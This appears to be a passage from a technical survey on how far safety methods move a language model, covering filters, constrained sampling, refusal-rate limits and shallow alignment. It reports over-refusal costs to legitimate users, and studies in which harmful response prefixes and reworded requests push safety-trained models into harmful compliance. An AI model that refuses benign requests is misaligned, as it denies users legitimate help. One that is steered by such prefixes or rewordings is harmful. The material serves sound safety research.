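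The third way, distributional policy gradient, draws samples from A as it trains and reinforces each accepted text in proportion to P(y)/A(y). As A improves, more samples pass and training speeds up. The best version first trained A on accepted responses to the prompt, to avoid the slow start. It raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, cutting the average number of draws from 435 to 2.4, with a distortion of 0.633 nats. The average similarity between texts was 0.372, close to that of S. On the happy-ending task, the average number of draws fell from 200 to 3.3.

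For comparison, Kim and colleagues tested a simple form of masking that lets the model write freely and forces "amazing" as the last token if the word has not yet appeared. Its KL(S‖Q) was 6.06 nats, and the upper limit for this constraint is 6.07, so this method was about as biased as masking can be.

They also tried to remove the remaining distortion with further sampling. They started from a deliberately poor A and compared only where in the text the word appeared. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws with a refined form of rejection sampling, and 10 times as many with a Markov chain method, which repeatedly proposes a replacement for the current response. Reducing it to a tenth took almost 10 and 50 times as many, respectively. Training A better usually took less computation.

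### Samplers that correct the mask

A system can correct the mask's bias using values that masking already computes. Let w(y) be the product of the allowed masses along a masked response y. Since Q(y) · w(y) = P(y), a system that accepts each masked response with probability w(y) draws exactly from S. In the two-token example, it would always accept AA and AB but accept BA only one time in a thousand.

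Ye and colleagues build their sampler on this rule. Its average acceptance rate is 1 − p, the same as for plain rejection sampling, so the mask doesn't save any draws. The mask helps when the system has to stop early. After K rejections, the sampler draws K more masked responses and picks one with probability proportional to w, so it always returns an allowed response. They report accuracy and time but no measured KL. On a task of finding database entries that match a query, increasing K from 1, which is equivalent to masking, to 4 raised the relevance score from 0.640 to 0.735 and the time from 20 to 77 seconds.

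AdapTrack corrects the response during generation. When the mask blocks tokens that hold most of the model's probability, the sampler may go back and replace earlier tokens. In the PyTorch example, it keeps "matrix" with a probability of about 0.91% and otherwise switches to another opening. On 1,000 real files that call functions from an old version of another library, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B chose the right function 35.6% of the time with masking and 49.3% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues chose these files because the problem was likely to occur in them. On HumanEval, a general programming test, the same model's gain was smaller, from 64.2% to 69.2%.

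*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain that starts from a masked response. In the simplest version, each step generates a new masked response and switches to it with probability w(new)/w(old), or always if that ratio is above 1. Ten steps would cut the share of BA in the two-token example from 50% to about 0.15%. On a set of program-synthesis problems, ten steps reduced the measured KL to about a fifth of masking's, and two other versions reduced it to a little under half.

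*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) instead makes rejection sampling less wasteful. Its method, CARS, samples a response without a mask, then records every forbidden continuation along the response's path and removes their total probability from later draws. The remaining responses keep their original proportions, so accepted responses follow S exactly from the first draw. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on translating 1,034 questions into SQL, a database query language. AWRS, an earlier method, develops ten partial responses in parallel.

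| Method | Generations per question | Correct queries | Measured KL (CARS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.00 | 52.5% | 3.2 |
| Markov chain, ten steps | 10.00 | 56.9% | 2.0 |
| AWRS | 10.00 | 56.7% | 2.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 2.06 | 57.6% | not given |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% | 1 |

Rejection sampling and CARS should score the same because they draw from the same distribution, and the difference between their scores is well within the noise. The KL ratios are useful for ranking methods but don't show how many nats of distortion masking added. Parys and colleagues estimate KL from 100 samples per task, which makes the estimate too high when the output is varied, so even an exact sampler scores above zero.

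Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling. Their method, SHIM, trains a small predictor of s(prefix) for each grammar, using 1,000 responses from the base model. The predictor takes as input the candidate token and the state of the program that checks the grammar. At each step, SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by the predictions and rescales. The table shows their results on a program-synthesis task with Mistral-7B, averaged over 14 grammars. They limited ASAp, an older sampler that adjusts its probabilities after every sample, to 100 samples per grammar.

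| Method | Average KL(S‖Q), nats | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM removed more than three quarters of the measured distortion and ran about as fast as masking. The results on four SQL queries were more mixed, and masking still did better on one.

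These figures probably understate how much masking distorts the output, because Özgü and colleagues compare the distributions only on valid responses that appeared among 1,000 draws from the base model. In the two-token example, 1,000 draws would miss BA 61% of the time. The comparison would then cover only AA and AB, which masking keeps in the right proportions, so the measured KL would be zero even though half of the masked output is BA.

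How well these corrections would work for rules about harm is unclear. They rely on a program that can tell, partway through a response, which tokens are still permissible, which is easy when the rule is a grammar. CARS can skip some of these checks and remain exact, but it then gains less information from each rejected response. Parys and colleagues report that it performs poorly when violations appear late and along many unrelated paths, because each rejection then rules out very little. In one task, which involved writing database test files, neither CARS nor any other exact method got 100 valid files from their Qwen models in 2,000 attempts. Harmful answers may pose the same problem, since they can start in many innocent ways. GUARD suits rules about harm better because it needs only a verdict on the finished response, but it requires training a new model for each rule. Kim and colleagues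 suggest using it for safety rules and for resisting prompts designed to defeat them, but they tested neither.

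## What can a filter achieve when it cannot reliably tell harmful from harmless?

A perfect filter moves the model by exactly the minimum, but real filters miss some harmful responses and reject some harmless ones. A filter's detection rate d is the share of harmful responses it rejects, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless responses it rejects. For example, a base model might have a harm rate of p = 0.1 and a filter might have d = 95% and f = 5%. This false-alarm rate is realistic, since *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a rate of 5.4% for one version of a filter that screens prompts.

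When the filter rejects an output, the system can draw again from the base model or send a fixed refusal. Both methods leave about the same amount of harm, but their KL divergences from the base model can be very different.

### Drawing again after a rejection

A draw passes the filter if it is harmful and missed, or harmless and correctly accepted. The acceptance rate is therefore

a = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) = 0.005 + 0.855 = 0.86

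and the remaining harm rate is the harmful part of this total:

q = p(1 − d)/a = 0.005/0.86 = 0.0058

The filter multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 1/19 here. On a prompt where 90% of the base model's responses are harmful, the same filter would leave a harm rate of 32%.

The KL divergence depends on whether the filter always gives the same response the same verdict. The judge in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does, because it always picks its most likely output. The system's output distribution is then the base model's distribution restricted to the accepted responses, so the divergence is −ln a = 0.151 nats, where a is the probability that the filter accepts a response from the base model. The minimum divergence needed to reduce the probability of a harmful response from 0.1 to the same 0.0058 is kl(0.0058, 0.1) = 0.082 nats.

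Most of the difference, 0.051 nats, comes from false alarms, which permanently remove 5% of the harmless responses by probability. The other 0.017 nats come from the harmful group, where only the responses the filter misses remain. If the filter instead made its errors at random, with the same chance of error for every response in a group, the responses within each group would keep their relative probabilities. The output would be Q\*, the closest model with that harm rate, and the divergence would be 0.082 nats. For given error rates, a filter that always makes the same decision on the same response moves the model furthest, because no filter can make a response more than 1/a times as likely.

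The table shows consistent filters with other error rates, all with p = 0.1.

| Detection | False alarms | Acceptance rate | Remaining harm | KL | Minimum KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 0.905 | 0.0055 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.905 | 0.0552 | 0.100 | 0.013 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.860 | 0.0058 | 0.151 | 0.082 |
| 99% | 5% | 0.856 | 0.0012 | 0.155 | 0.099 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.725 | 0.0069 | 0.322 | 0.079 |

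The filters in the first two rows accept the same share of responses and move the model the same distance, but the second leaves ten times as much harm. A developer can estimate the divergence by counting draws, but the count does not show whether the filter is rejecting the right responses. Raising detection from 95% to 99% cuts the remaining harm to a fifth and adds only 0.005 nats of divergence. Raising false alarms from 5% to 20% more than doubles the divergence and makes the output slightly more harmful, because the filter accepts fewer harmless responses.

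A consistent filter moves the model's output distribution by a total variation distance equal to the share of responses it rejects. If 10% of responses are harmful, a filter with 95% detection and 5% false alarms rejects a share of 0.14, made up of 0.095 harmful and 0.045 harmless responses. If a developer trains a model to imitate the accepted responses and it ends up δ nats from their distribution, Lee and colleagues prove that its total variation from the base model is at most √(δ/2) + 1 − a, where a is the share of responses accepted. An imitation error of 0.02 nats would raise this upper bound from 0.14 to 0.24.

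### Replacing the answer with a refusal

Many systems replace a rejected answer with a fixed message. Let b be the share of outputs that the filter rejects, and let ρ be the base model's probability of writing that exact message. If the filter accepts the message itself, its probability rises from ρ to b + ρ. Every other accepted response keeps its original probability and adds nothing to the KL, and neither do the rejected responses, whose probability falls to zero. The divergence is therefore

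KL(Q‖P) = (b + ρ) · ln((b + ρ)/ρ)

The total variation is b, whatever the message. The table shows the KL when the filter replaces 1% of outputs.

| Base probability of the message | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.0105 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0139 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0264 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.0921 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 0.161 |

Even a 20-token message has a probability of only about one in a billion if the base model gives each token a 35% chance. Replacing 1% of outputs with such a message moves the output distribution by 0.161 nats, about 16 times the minimum for removing 1% of outputs. Each further thousandfold drop in the message's probability adds 0.07 nats.

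Suppose the filter that rejects 14% of outputs replaces each one with a fixed message instead of resampling. If the original model would produce that message with probability one in a billion, the divergence rises from 0.151 nats to 2.63. The harm rate falls slightly, from 0.0058 to 0.005, because the system makes no further draws that might produce a harmful response that the filter misses.

KL therefore also rises when a filter uses harmless wording that the base model rarely produces. Suppose the base model already refuses 10% of the time, in various words, and the filter replaces the harmful 1% of outputs with a refusal the base model would almost never write. If we count all refusals as one outcome, their total probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, and the divergence is 0.0105 nats. The other 0.15 nats come only from the unfamiliar phrasing. A KL limit of 0.05 nats would rule out this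 filter but allow one that sampled its refusals from the base model. The lower bound holds in both cases, but a measured KL far above it may reflect only a company's standard wording.

### A limit on answering and refusing correctly

The error rates have limits, because a system can treat two prompts differently only if something it computes from them differs. In *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove such a limit for systems that either answer or refuse. They define reliability R as the probability of answering a benign prompt and safety S as the probability of refusing a hazardous one.

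The system first turns the prompt into a hidden state h, the set of numbers inside the network from which it produces its response. Let P₊ be the distribution of hidden states for benign prompts and P₋ the distribution for hazardous ones. Unlike P and Q, these describe a single model on two kinds of prompt. The theorem states that

logit(R) + logit(S) ≤ K_h

where logit(u) = ln(u/(1 − u)) is the log odds and K_h is the sum of the two max-divergences, D∞(P₊‖P₋) + D∞(P₋‖P₊).

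The proof takes three steps:

1. By the definition of max-divergence, no hidden state is more than exp(D∞(P₊‖P₋)) times as likely for benign prompts as for hazardous ones. The chance of an answer depends only on the hidden state, so the same limit applies to answers: R ≤ exp(D∞(P₊‖P₋)) · (1 − S).
2. The same argument for refusals gives S ≤ exp(D∞(P₋‖P₊)) · (1 − R).
3. Multiplying the two inequalities and dividing by (1 − R)(1 − S) gives RS/((1 − R)(1 − S)) ≤ exp(K_h). The logarithm of the left-hand side is logit(R) + logit(S).

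Suppose K_h = 4. A system that answers 95% of benign prompts can refuse at most 74% of hazardous ones. If it answers 99%, it can refuse at most 36%. If the two rates are equal, they can be at most 88%. Reaching 95% on both requires a K_h of at least 5.9, and reaching 99% on both requires at least 9.2.

Yi and colleagues show that a system reaches the limit only if every hidden state that leads to an answer has the largest possible ratio P₊(h)/P₋(h), and every state that leads to a refusal has the smallest. A real system stays below the limit because some of its hidden states give weaker evidence either way.

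### The refusal data

Yi and colleagues compare their theory with two experiments in which researchers varied a system's refusal threshold. In the first, *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each response with a special token marking it as a refusal or an answer. The model refuses if the probability of the refusal token reaches the threshold. They tested it on 1,000 queries it should refuse and 379 it should answer. Safety is only one of the five categories of query to refuse, and the others include incomplete questions and requests the model cannot fulfil.

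For the second experiment, reported in *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions about taking part in medical research. A classifier screens out questions beyond the chatbot's scope. They tested it on 36 legitimate questions and 100 that it should refuse, including requests for advice that could improperly influence someone's decision to take part.

Yi and colleagues read the values of R and S off the published graphs and computed K = logit(R) + logit(S) at each threshold.

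| Experiment | Points used | Mean K | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tokens | 12 | 3.47 | 0.16 | 3.21–3.77 |
| RESPECT | 19 | 4.23 | 0.46 | 3.37–5.24 |

In the refusal-token data, K stays fairly steady while R rises from 37% to 92% and S falls from 98% to 71%. The RESPECT data are noisier, partly because the test has only 100 questions. Refusing 99 of them instead of 98 raises logit(S) by 0.70, which is more than the standard deviation.

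These data roughly fit a statistical model of answering and refusing that Yi and colleagues also propose, in which K stays constant as the threshold changes. That prediction is separate from the theorem, which establishes only that K cannot exceed K_h. Neither experiment measured K_h, so the data show that it is at least about as large as the observed K but give no upper limit.

A steady K doesn't imply a finite K_h, either. Suppose a system refuses when a score passes a threshold, and the scores for benign and hazardous prompts are normally distributed with equal standard deviations and means two standard deviations apart. K is 3.34 when both rates are 84%, and 3.76 when one is 98% and the other 50%, a range similar to that in the refusal-token data. But K_h is infinite, because the ratio between the two densities grows without limit in the tails.

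*RESPECT* also contains evidence that the observed curve reflects one classifier's accuracy, not a limit set by the questions. Adding the classifier raised correct refusals from 94% to 97% but cut answers to legitimate questions from 86% to 69%. A simpler system, which gave the language model the whole consent form, answered all 36 legitimate questions and refused 90% of those it should have refused. Answering every legitimate question would make K infinite, but 36 questions are too few to show that the true rate is 100%.

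### The total variation version

A simpler limit uses total variation in place of the max-divergences:

R + S ≤ 1 + TV(P₊, P₋)

The proof is that the chance of answering a benign prompt, R, minus the chance of answering a hazardous one, 1 − S, cannot exceed the total variation distance between the hidden-state distributions for the two kinds of prompt. A system that answers 95% of benign prompts and refuses 95% of hazardous ones therefore needs a distance of at least 0.90.

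Statisticians know this result as Le Cam's lemma. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) states that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is exactly 1 − TV. A filter achieves this minimum by answering when the hidden state is more likely for benign prompts than for harmful ones, and refusing otherwise. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) concludes that some error is unavoidable unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

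R + S − 1 is a common measure of filter quality called Youden's J, which *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses to choose the thresholds of safety classifiers. Total variation is thus the highest J that any filter reading the same hidden states could reach. In the refusal-token data, the best J is 0.645.

The two limits behave differently when a few hidden states occur only with hazardous prompts. If one hazardous prompt in a million produces a state that no benign prompt can produce, K_h is infinite, even if the hidden states barely separate the other hazardous prompts from benign ones. That state adds at most one-millionth to the total variation, so the simpler limit still restricts R and S.

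### Can K_h be infinite in real networks?

K_h is probably infinite in most real networks if every prompt counts as either benign or hazardous. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. A benign prompt and a hazardous prompt then never share a hidden state. This makes both max-divergences infinite and the total variation 1, so neither limit prevents R and S from reaching 100% together.

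In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a smooth function of the network's weights. For the standard components of these models, such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initialisation therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and they show that gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

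The researchers also looked for matching states in existing models and found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of final-layer states was 0.62 apart, far above the 0.000001 threshold for a match. The states also stayed distinct when the researchers stored the weights with as few as 4 bits each. An algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to output distributions.

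Two different prompts could still produce the same state if they differed only in words with identical internal representations, or if rounding removed the difference between their states, since the proof assumes exact real numbers. But a few matches would not make K_h finite. K_h depends on the largest ratio, so a single state that occurs with only one kind of prompt makes it infinite.

Researchers have had this problem with other information measures. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers is often either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights, because tiny variations in the layers' values preserve everything about the input. Earlier work avoided this by rounding these values into bins. Rounding could also make K_h finite, but K_h would then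 depend on the bin size.

The limits become informative again when the same prompt can be benign or hazardous depending on who sends it. For example, a locked-out homeowner and a burglar may send identical prompts. Suppose that 30% of hazardous prompts are indistinguishable from benign ones, while the other 70% never come from benign users. K_h is still infinite because of that 70%, but the total variation is 0.7. A system that answers 95% of benign prompts can therefore refuse at most 75% of hazardous ones.

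The first step in the theorem's proof gives a tighter limit. No hidden state is more than 1/0.3 times as likely for benign prompts as for hazardous ones, so S ≤ 1 − 0.3R, which is 71.5% when R is 95%. This limit is exact because the system must answer the indistinguishable hazardous prompts as often as it answers benign ones. The step is useful here because it requires only one of the two max-divergences to be finite.

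*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows that computational limits can prevent a filter from using the information in a prompt, even when the prompt contains everything the filter needs, and that divergence does not capture this obstacle.

### The cost to legitimate users

On a prompt with no harmful responses, the minimum change is zero, so any movement there has no safety benefit. Suppose an output filter always gives the same response the same verdict, wrongly flags 5% of the model's responses to such a prompt, and draws again whenever it flags one. It still moves the model by 0.051 nats on that prompt. A prompt filter concentrates the movement on fewer prompts. If it wrongly blocks a prompt and always sends the same refusal, which the model would have given one time in a billion, the divergence on that prompt is 20.7 nats.

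*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) calls false alarms an "invisible cost on legitimate use" and reports that its filter flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts, averaged over seven test sets. The average includes several sets of maths, coding and exam questions, almost none of which the filter flagged. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions closer to everyday use, it flagged 2.9% to 6.1%, depending on the underlying model.

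A safety rule can also prevent a system from giving the right answer when it knows that answer and recognises the request as benign. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the capped estimate of the probability that a patient needs urgent care. If the true probability is 0.8, lowering the cap from 0.5 to 0.1 widens the gap between the right answer and the closest permitted one from 0.193 to 1.36 nats.

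This gap is KL(ideal‖system), where "ideal" is the distribution the user wants. It is infinite if the rule completely forbids an answer that the ideal includes. Mguni and colleagues prove that if the gap is at least ε in a share β of cases, the average gap is at least βε. For example, if the rule caps a probability at 0.5 and the true probability is at least 0.8 in a tenth of cases, the average gap is at least 0.019 nats. Because this minimum comes from the rule, only a looser rule can reduce it, not more data or a more capable model.

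The example is hypothetical, and a gap in nats does not measure harm to patients. A cap of 0.5 changes no decisions if a clinician orders urgent care whenever the estimate is above 0.4, but if the threshold is 0.6, the capped estimate can never trigger urgent care, even for the patients who need it most.

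## When do averages make the bounds uninformative?

Each bound so far applies to one response to one prompt. Developers usually report averages, such as a harm rate over a few hundred test prompts or a KL divergence per token. The bounds still hold for averages, but an average can be near zero even when the change is large on a few prompts, at a few tokens or over many uses.

### A few bad prompts

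Suppose a model gives harmful responses 99% of the time on 1% of prompts and never on the others. Its average harm rate is 0.0099. Entering that average into the formula for removing all harm gives −ln(1 − 0.0099), or about 0.010 nats. But the formula applies to a single prompt. Each affected prompt needs a change of at least −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, and the others need none, so the true minimum average is 0.046 nats. Using the average harm rate therefore underestimates the minimum average change by a factor of 4.6 and the change needed on each affected prompt by a factor of about 460.

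The error arises because −ln(1 − p) is convex: its slope, 1/(1 − p), rises from 1 at p = 0 to 100 at p = 0.99. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is never below its value at the average input. The table shows the same average harm rate, 0.0099, spread over different shares of the prompts.

| Share of prompts affected | Harm rate on those prompts | Minimum KL on each | Minimum average KL |
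|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0099 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| 2% | 0.495 | 0.683 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.046 |
| 0.99% | 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.068 |

Concentrating the harm on fewer prompts hardly affects the minimum average until harm is nearly certain on those prompts. As it gets closer to certain, the minimum average grows without limit, even though the average harm rate stays the same. Total variation doesn't have this problem, because the minimum for removing harm from a prompt is the prompt's harm rate p, so the average minimum equals the average harm rate however the harm is spread.

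The same reasoning covers partial reductions. If we treat each prompt and its response as a single outcome, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over these pairs is the average of the per-prompt divergences, because both models receive the same prompts. Sorting the pairs into harmful and harmless discards the prompt, and grouping outcomes cannot increase a divergence, so the average of kl(q, p) over prompts is at least kl(average q, average p). A developer who knows only the average rates still has a valid lower bound, but it may be far too low.

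A small test can also miss the affected prompts entirely. If 1% of prompts are affected, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst prompts in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing a given behaviour, which is the harm rate p when that behaviour is harmful. Let pₙ be the rate that only one prompt in n exceeds. They find that −ln pₙ falls roughly as a power of n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln pₙ by about the same factor. For example, if p₁₀₀ is 0.0001 and p₁₀₀₀ is 0.001, −ln pₙ has dropped from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n give a p₁₀₀₀₀₀ of about 0.02.

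When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is good enough to warn a developer about a problem, but not to calculate a minimum divergence precisely. The forecasts depend on the ten highest-scoring test prompts and on the assumption that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains.

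### A million uses

Suppose every prompt has a harm rate of one in 10,000. Removing the harm requires a divergence of at least 0.0001 nats per response. Divergences add across independent responses, so the minimum over a million responses is 100 nats.

| Number of responses | Chance of any harm under the base model | Minimum KL for removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
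| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 100 |

The base model gives n harmless responses in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the minimum total KL is minus the logarithm of that probability. The chance of a million harmless responses in a row is therefore e^(−100).

The per-response figure is the right measure of how much an individual user's answer will change, or how large a KL penalty will be in training, where the reward is also per response. To ask whether a whole deployment will be free of harm, we need the total. Comparing one figure with the other would be a mistake, because a model that moves 100 nats in total over a million responses has changed far less than one that moves 9 nats on each response, as some of the models in the BeaverTails comparison could.

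Jones and colleagues use the term aggregate risk for the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour. If the prompts have harm rates p₁ to pₙ, this is 1 − (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − pₙ). The minimum KL for removing all the harm is −ln(1 − aggregate risk), so either number determines the other. Both are hard to measure before release because, as Jones and colleagues note, tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 responses contains no harmful responses 90% of the time.

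KL divergence is also a poor guide to how much rare harm remains. Cutting the rate of harmful responses from one in 10,000 to one in a million requires a divergence of at least 94.4 nats over a million responses, and still leaves a 63% chance of at least one harmful response. Cutting the rate to one in 100 million reduces that chance to 1% but raises the minimum only to 99.9 nats. The two minimums differ by about 0.0000055 nats per response, which no developer could detect by measuring divergence.

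### A few early tokens

The chain rule splits a response's KL divergence token by token, and nearly all of it can fall on the first few tokens. For example, a base model might start its reply to a prompt with "Sure" 99% of the time and then always comply, and start with "Sorry" the other 1% and then refuse. The closest harmless model always starts with "Sorry" and then continues as the base model would. Its KL divergence from the base model is 4.6 nats, all from the first token. Over a 500-token response, this averages 0.009 nats per token, even though the model has gone from complying 99% of the time to always refusing.

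Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two early open models. They compared each model's next-token probabilities before and after safety training, at every position in harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety-trained Llama began its own responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. Making the original Llama, without safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" was enough to reduce its harm rate from 68.6% to 2.1%.

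Qi and colleagues call a change of this kind shallow. A deep change would also let the model return to a safe response after a harmful start. In their tests, the safety-trained models often failed to do so, and the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over half as the researchers began the response with more of a harmful answer.

These per-token figures do not sum to KL(Q‖P), because they are based on harmful answers that the safety-trained model almost never writes. KL(Q‖P) gives little weight to prefixes that the safety-trained model rarely reaches. Two models can therefore have almost the same divergence from the base model but behave very differently after a harmful start.

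### Where training acts

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow changes are the expected result of standard training. Let hₜ be the probability that a response will be harmful, given its first t tokens. Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ, and proves that the harm information at all positions adds up to the total variance of harm.

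In the locked-house example, the expected harm starts at 0.2. It rises to 1/3 if the base model opens with "Sure" and drops to 0 otherwise. After "Sure", it rises to 1 if the model begins the lock-picking instructions and drops to 0 if it recommends a locksmith. The opening has harm information of 0.027 and the next choice has 0.133, which sum to the variance of the harm, 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16. The rest of the instructions have none, because the harm is already determined.

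Young then proves that the gradient of expected harm, which tells training how to adjust the weights, is

Σₜ average over prefixes of Cov(hₜ, ∇ ln Q(yₜ | prefix))

The covariance measures how the expected harm after each possible next token varies with the weights' effect on that token's probability. If every next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young calls the last position that can still affect harm the "harm horizon". Beyond it, the harm penalty provides no training signal for changing the model's choices, however long training lasts.

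Young also shows that, with a KL penalty and a small penalty on harm, the divergence at each position is at most roughly proportional to that position's harm information. In the locked-house example, about a sixth of the divergence occurs at the opening and five sixths at the choice after "Sure". This agrees with the minimum-divergence result, since the safe-conditioned distribution S continues exactly like the base model once harm is no longer possible.

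The zero-gradient theorem requires the first tokens to fully determine the harm. If a model sometimes reverts to a refusal halfway through, later positions still carry some harm information and receive a weak training signal. The divergence result also treats each position separately, but a real network uses the same weights at every position, so training aimed at the first tokens can change later ones too. Young's analysis covers one prompt at a time and gives no method for combining harm information across prompts.

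To make changes deeper, Young proposes an extra penalty whenever the model fails to start recovering after a harmful prefix. At a given prefix, a penalty of size m raises the log odds of recovery by m. If the base model recovers once in 1,000 attempts, a penalty of 6.9 raises this to one in two, which adds 2.76 nats of divergence at that prefix. Young concludes that deeper alignment requires more total divergence, but the increase in KL(Q‖P) can be tiny. If the modified model reaches the harmful prefix only once in 1,000 responses, the recovery adds 0.003 nats to KL(Q‖P).

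### Evidence of deeper changes

Some recent methods change more than the opening of a response. Sun and colleagues compared models before and after SAVeR² training, which rewards a reasoning model for both safe assessments of requests and safe final answers. At each position k, they averaged the next-token KL(Q‖P) over all samples of at least k tokens. The divergence stayed high throughout the response on safety data and very low on general data.

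The share of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses with safe reasoning also rose, from 24.6% to 77.9% on the Beyond Safe Answer benchmark. Ordinary GRPO reached only 27.3%, although its final answers were just as safe. This is compatible with Young's theory, because if harmful reasoning counts as harm, a response can become harmful long after its opening, so the harm horizon comes later.

A sustained divergence is weaker evidence than the improvement in reasoning, because it may partly reflect a new writing style. *EOPSA* (2026) trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities, and it classified the tokens where the two models differed most. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of these and accounted for 48.3% of the KL, more than twice as much per token as the others. Over half of the KL still came from function words and other tokens with no clear connection to safety.

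*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Across three models, suppression between token positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged version of it, so even standard DPO had an effect well past the opening. One likely reason is that DPO trains on complete unsafe responses from a dataset, while Young's gradient formula averages over the model's own responses.

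A concentrated change can occur later than the first token. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. They measured KL per token and found that training had most of its effect on the assessment and decision. The decision also controlled the reply, which was safe in every case when they forced the decision to be "refuse", even before training. With training, the share of safe responses across five sets of multi-turn conversations rose from 66.3% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An average over the whole response would dilute this change with the many tokens of the reply.

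### Training under one condition, deployment under another

Harm rates and divergences also depend on a model's instructions and settings. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of four sizes on 1,636 harmful requests, using the same weights with reasoning mode off and on. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, although the increase for the largest model was not statistically significant.

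Wording had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of one benchmark's requests as originally worded, but with 91.5% under the most effective of 20 rewordings. Removing the harm requires an average change of at least 0.14 nats at the first rate and 2.47 nats at the second. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves under certain assumptions that averages over ordinary prompts do not bound behaviour on specially chosen ones.

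Latif and colleagues then tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. During training they added a guardrail, a system prompt telling the model to assess each request and refuse harmful ones. They removed it for the final test, because users of open models may not include one. They compared three methods:

- Evolution strategies (ES) makes random changes to the weights and combines them according to how well each one scores.
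- ESPG adds a pull back towards the original weights.
- GRPO used the same reward with a KL penalty of β = 0.04.

The test used 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each.

| Model | Training prompts | Unsafe responses | Change from original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 15.4% | – |
| ES | 30 | 13.8% | −3.9 to +0.4 points |
| ESPG | 30 | 9.9% | −7.6 to −3.5 points |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | −1.9 to +1.6 points |

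With the guardrail in place, GRPO's average reward on 40 validation prompts rose from about 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150, the version used for testing. Tests without the guardrail showed no clear improvement in safety. The experiment does not prove that removing the guardrail caused the difference, because the prompts and sampling settings also changed. Each method had only one training run, and the different training sets make GRPO hard to compare with the other two.

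In an appendix, Latif and colleagues prove that if the average KL over a set of prompts is κ, the average harm rate on those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2). They apply Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and then Jensen's inequality to the average. Both averages must come from the same prompts under the same instructions. The training software measured KL during GRPO with the guardrail, so those measurements could not have bounded the change in the unsafe rate without it.

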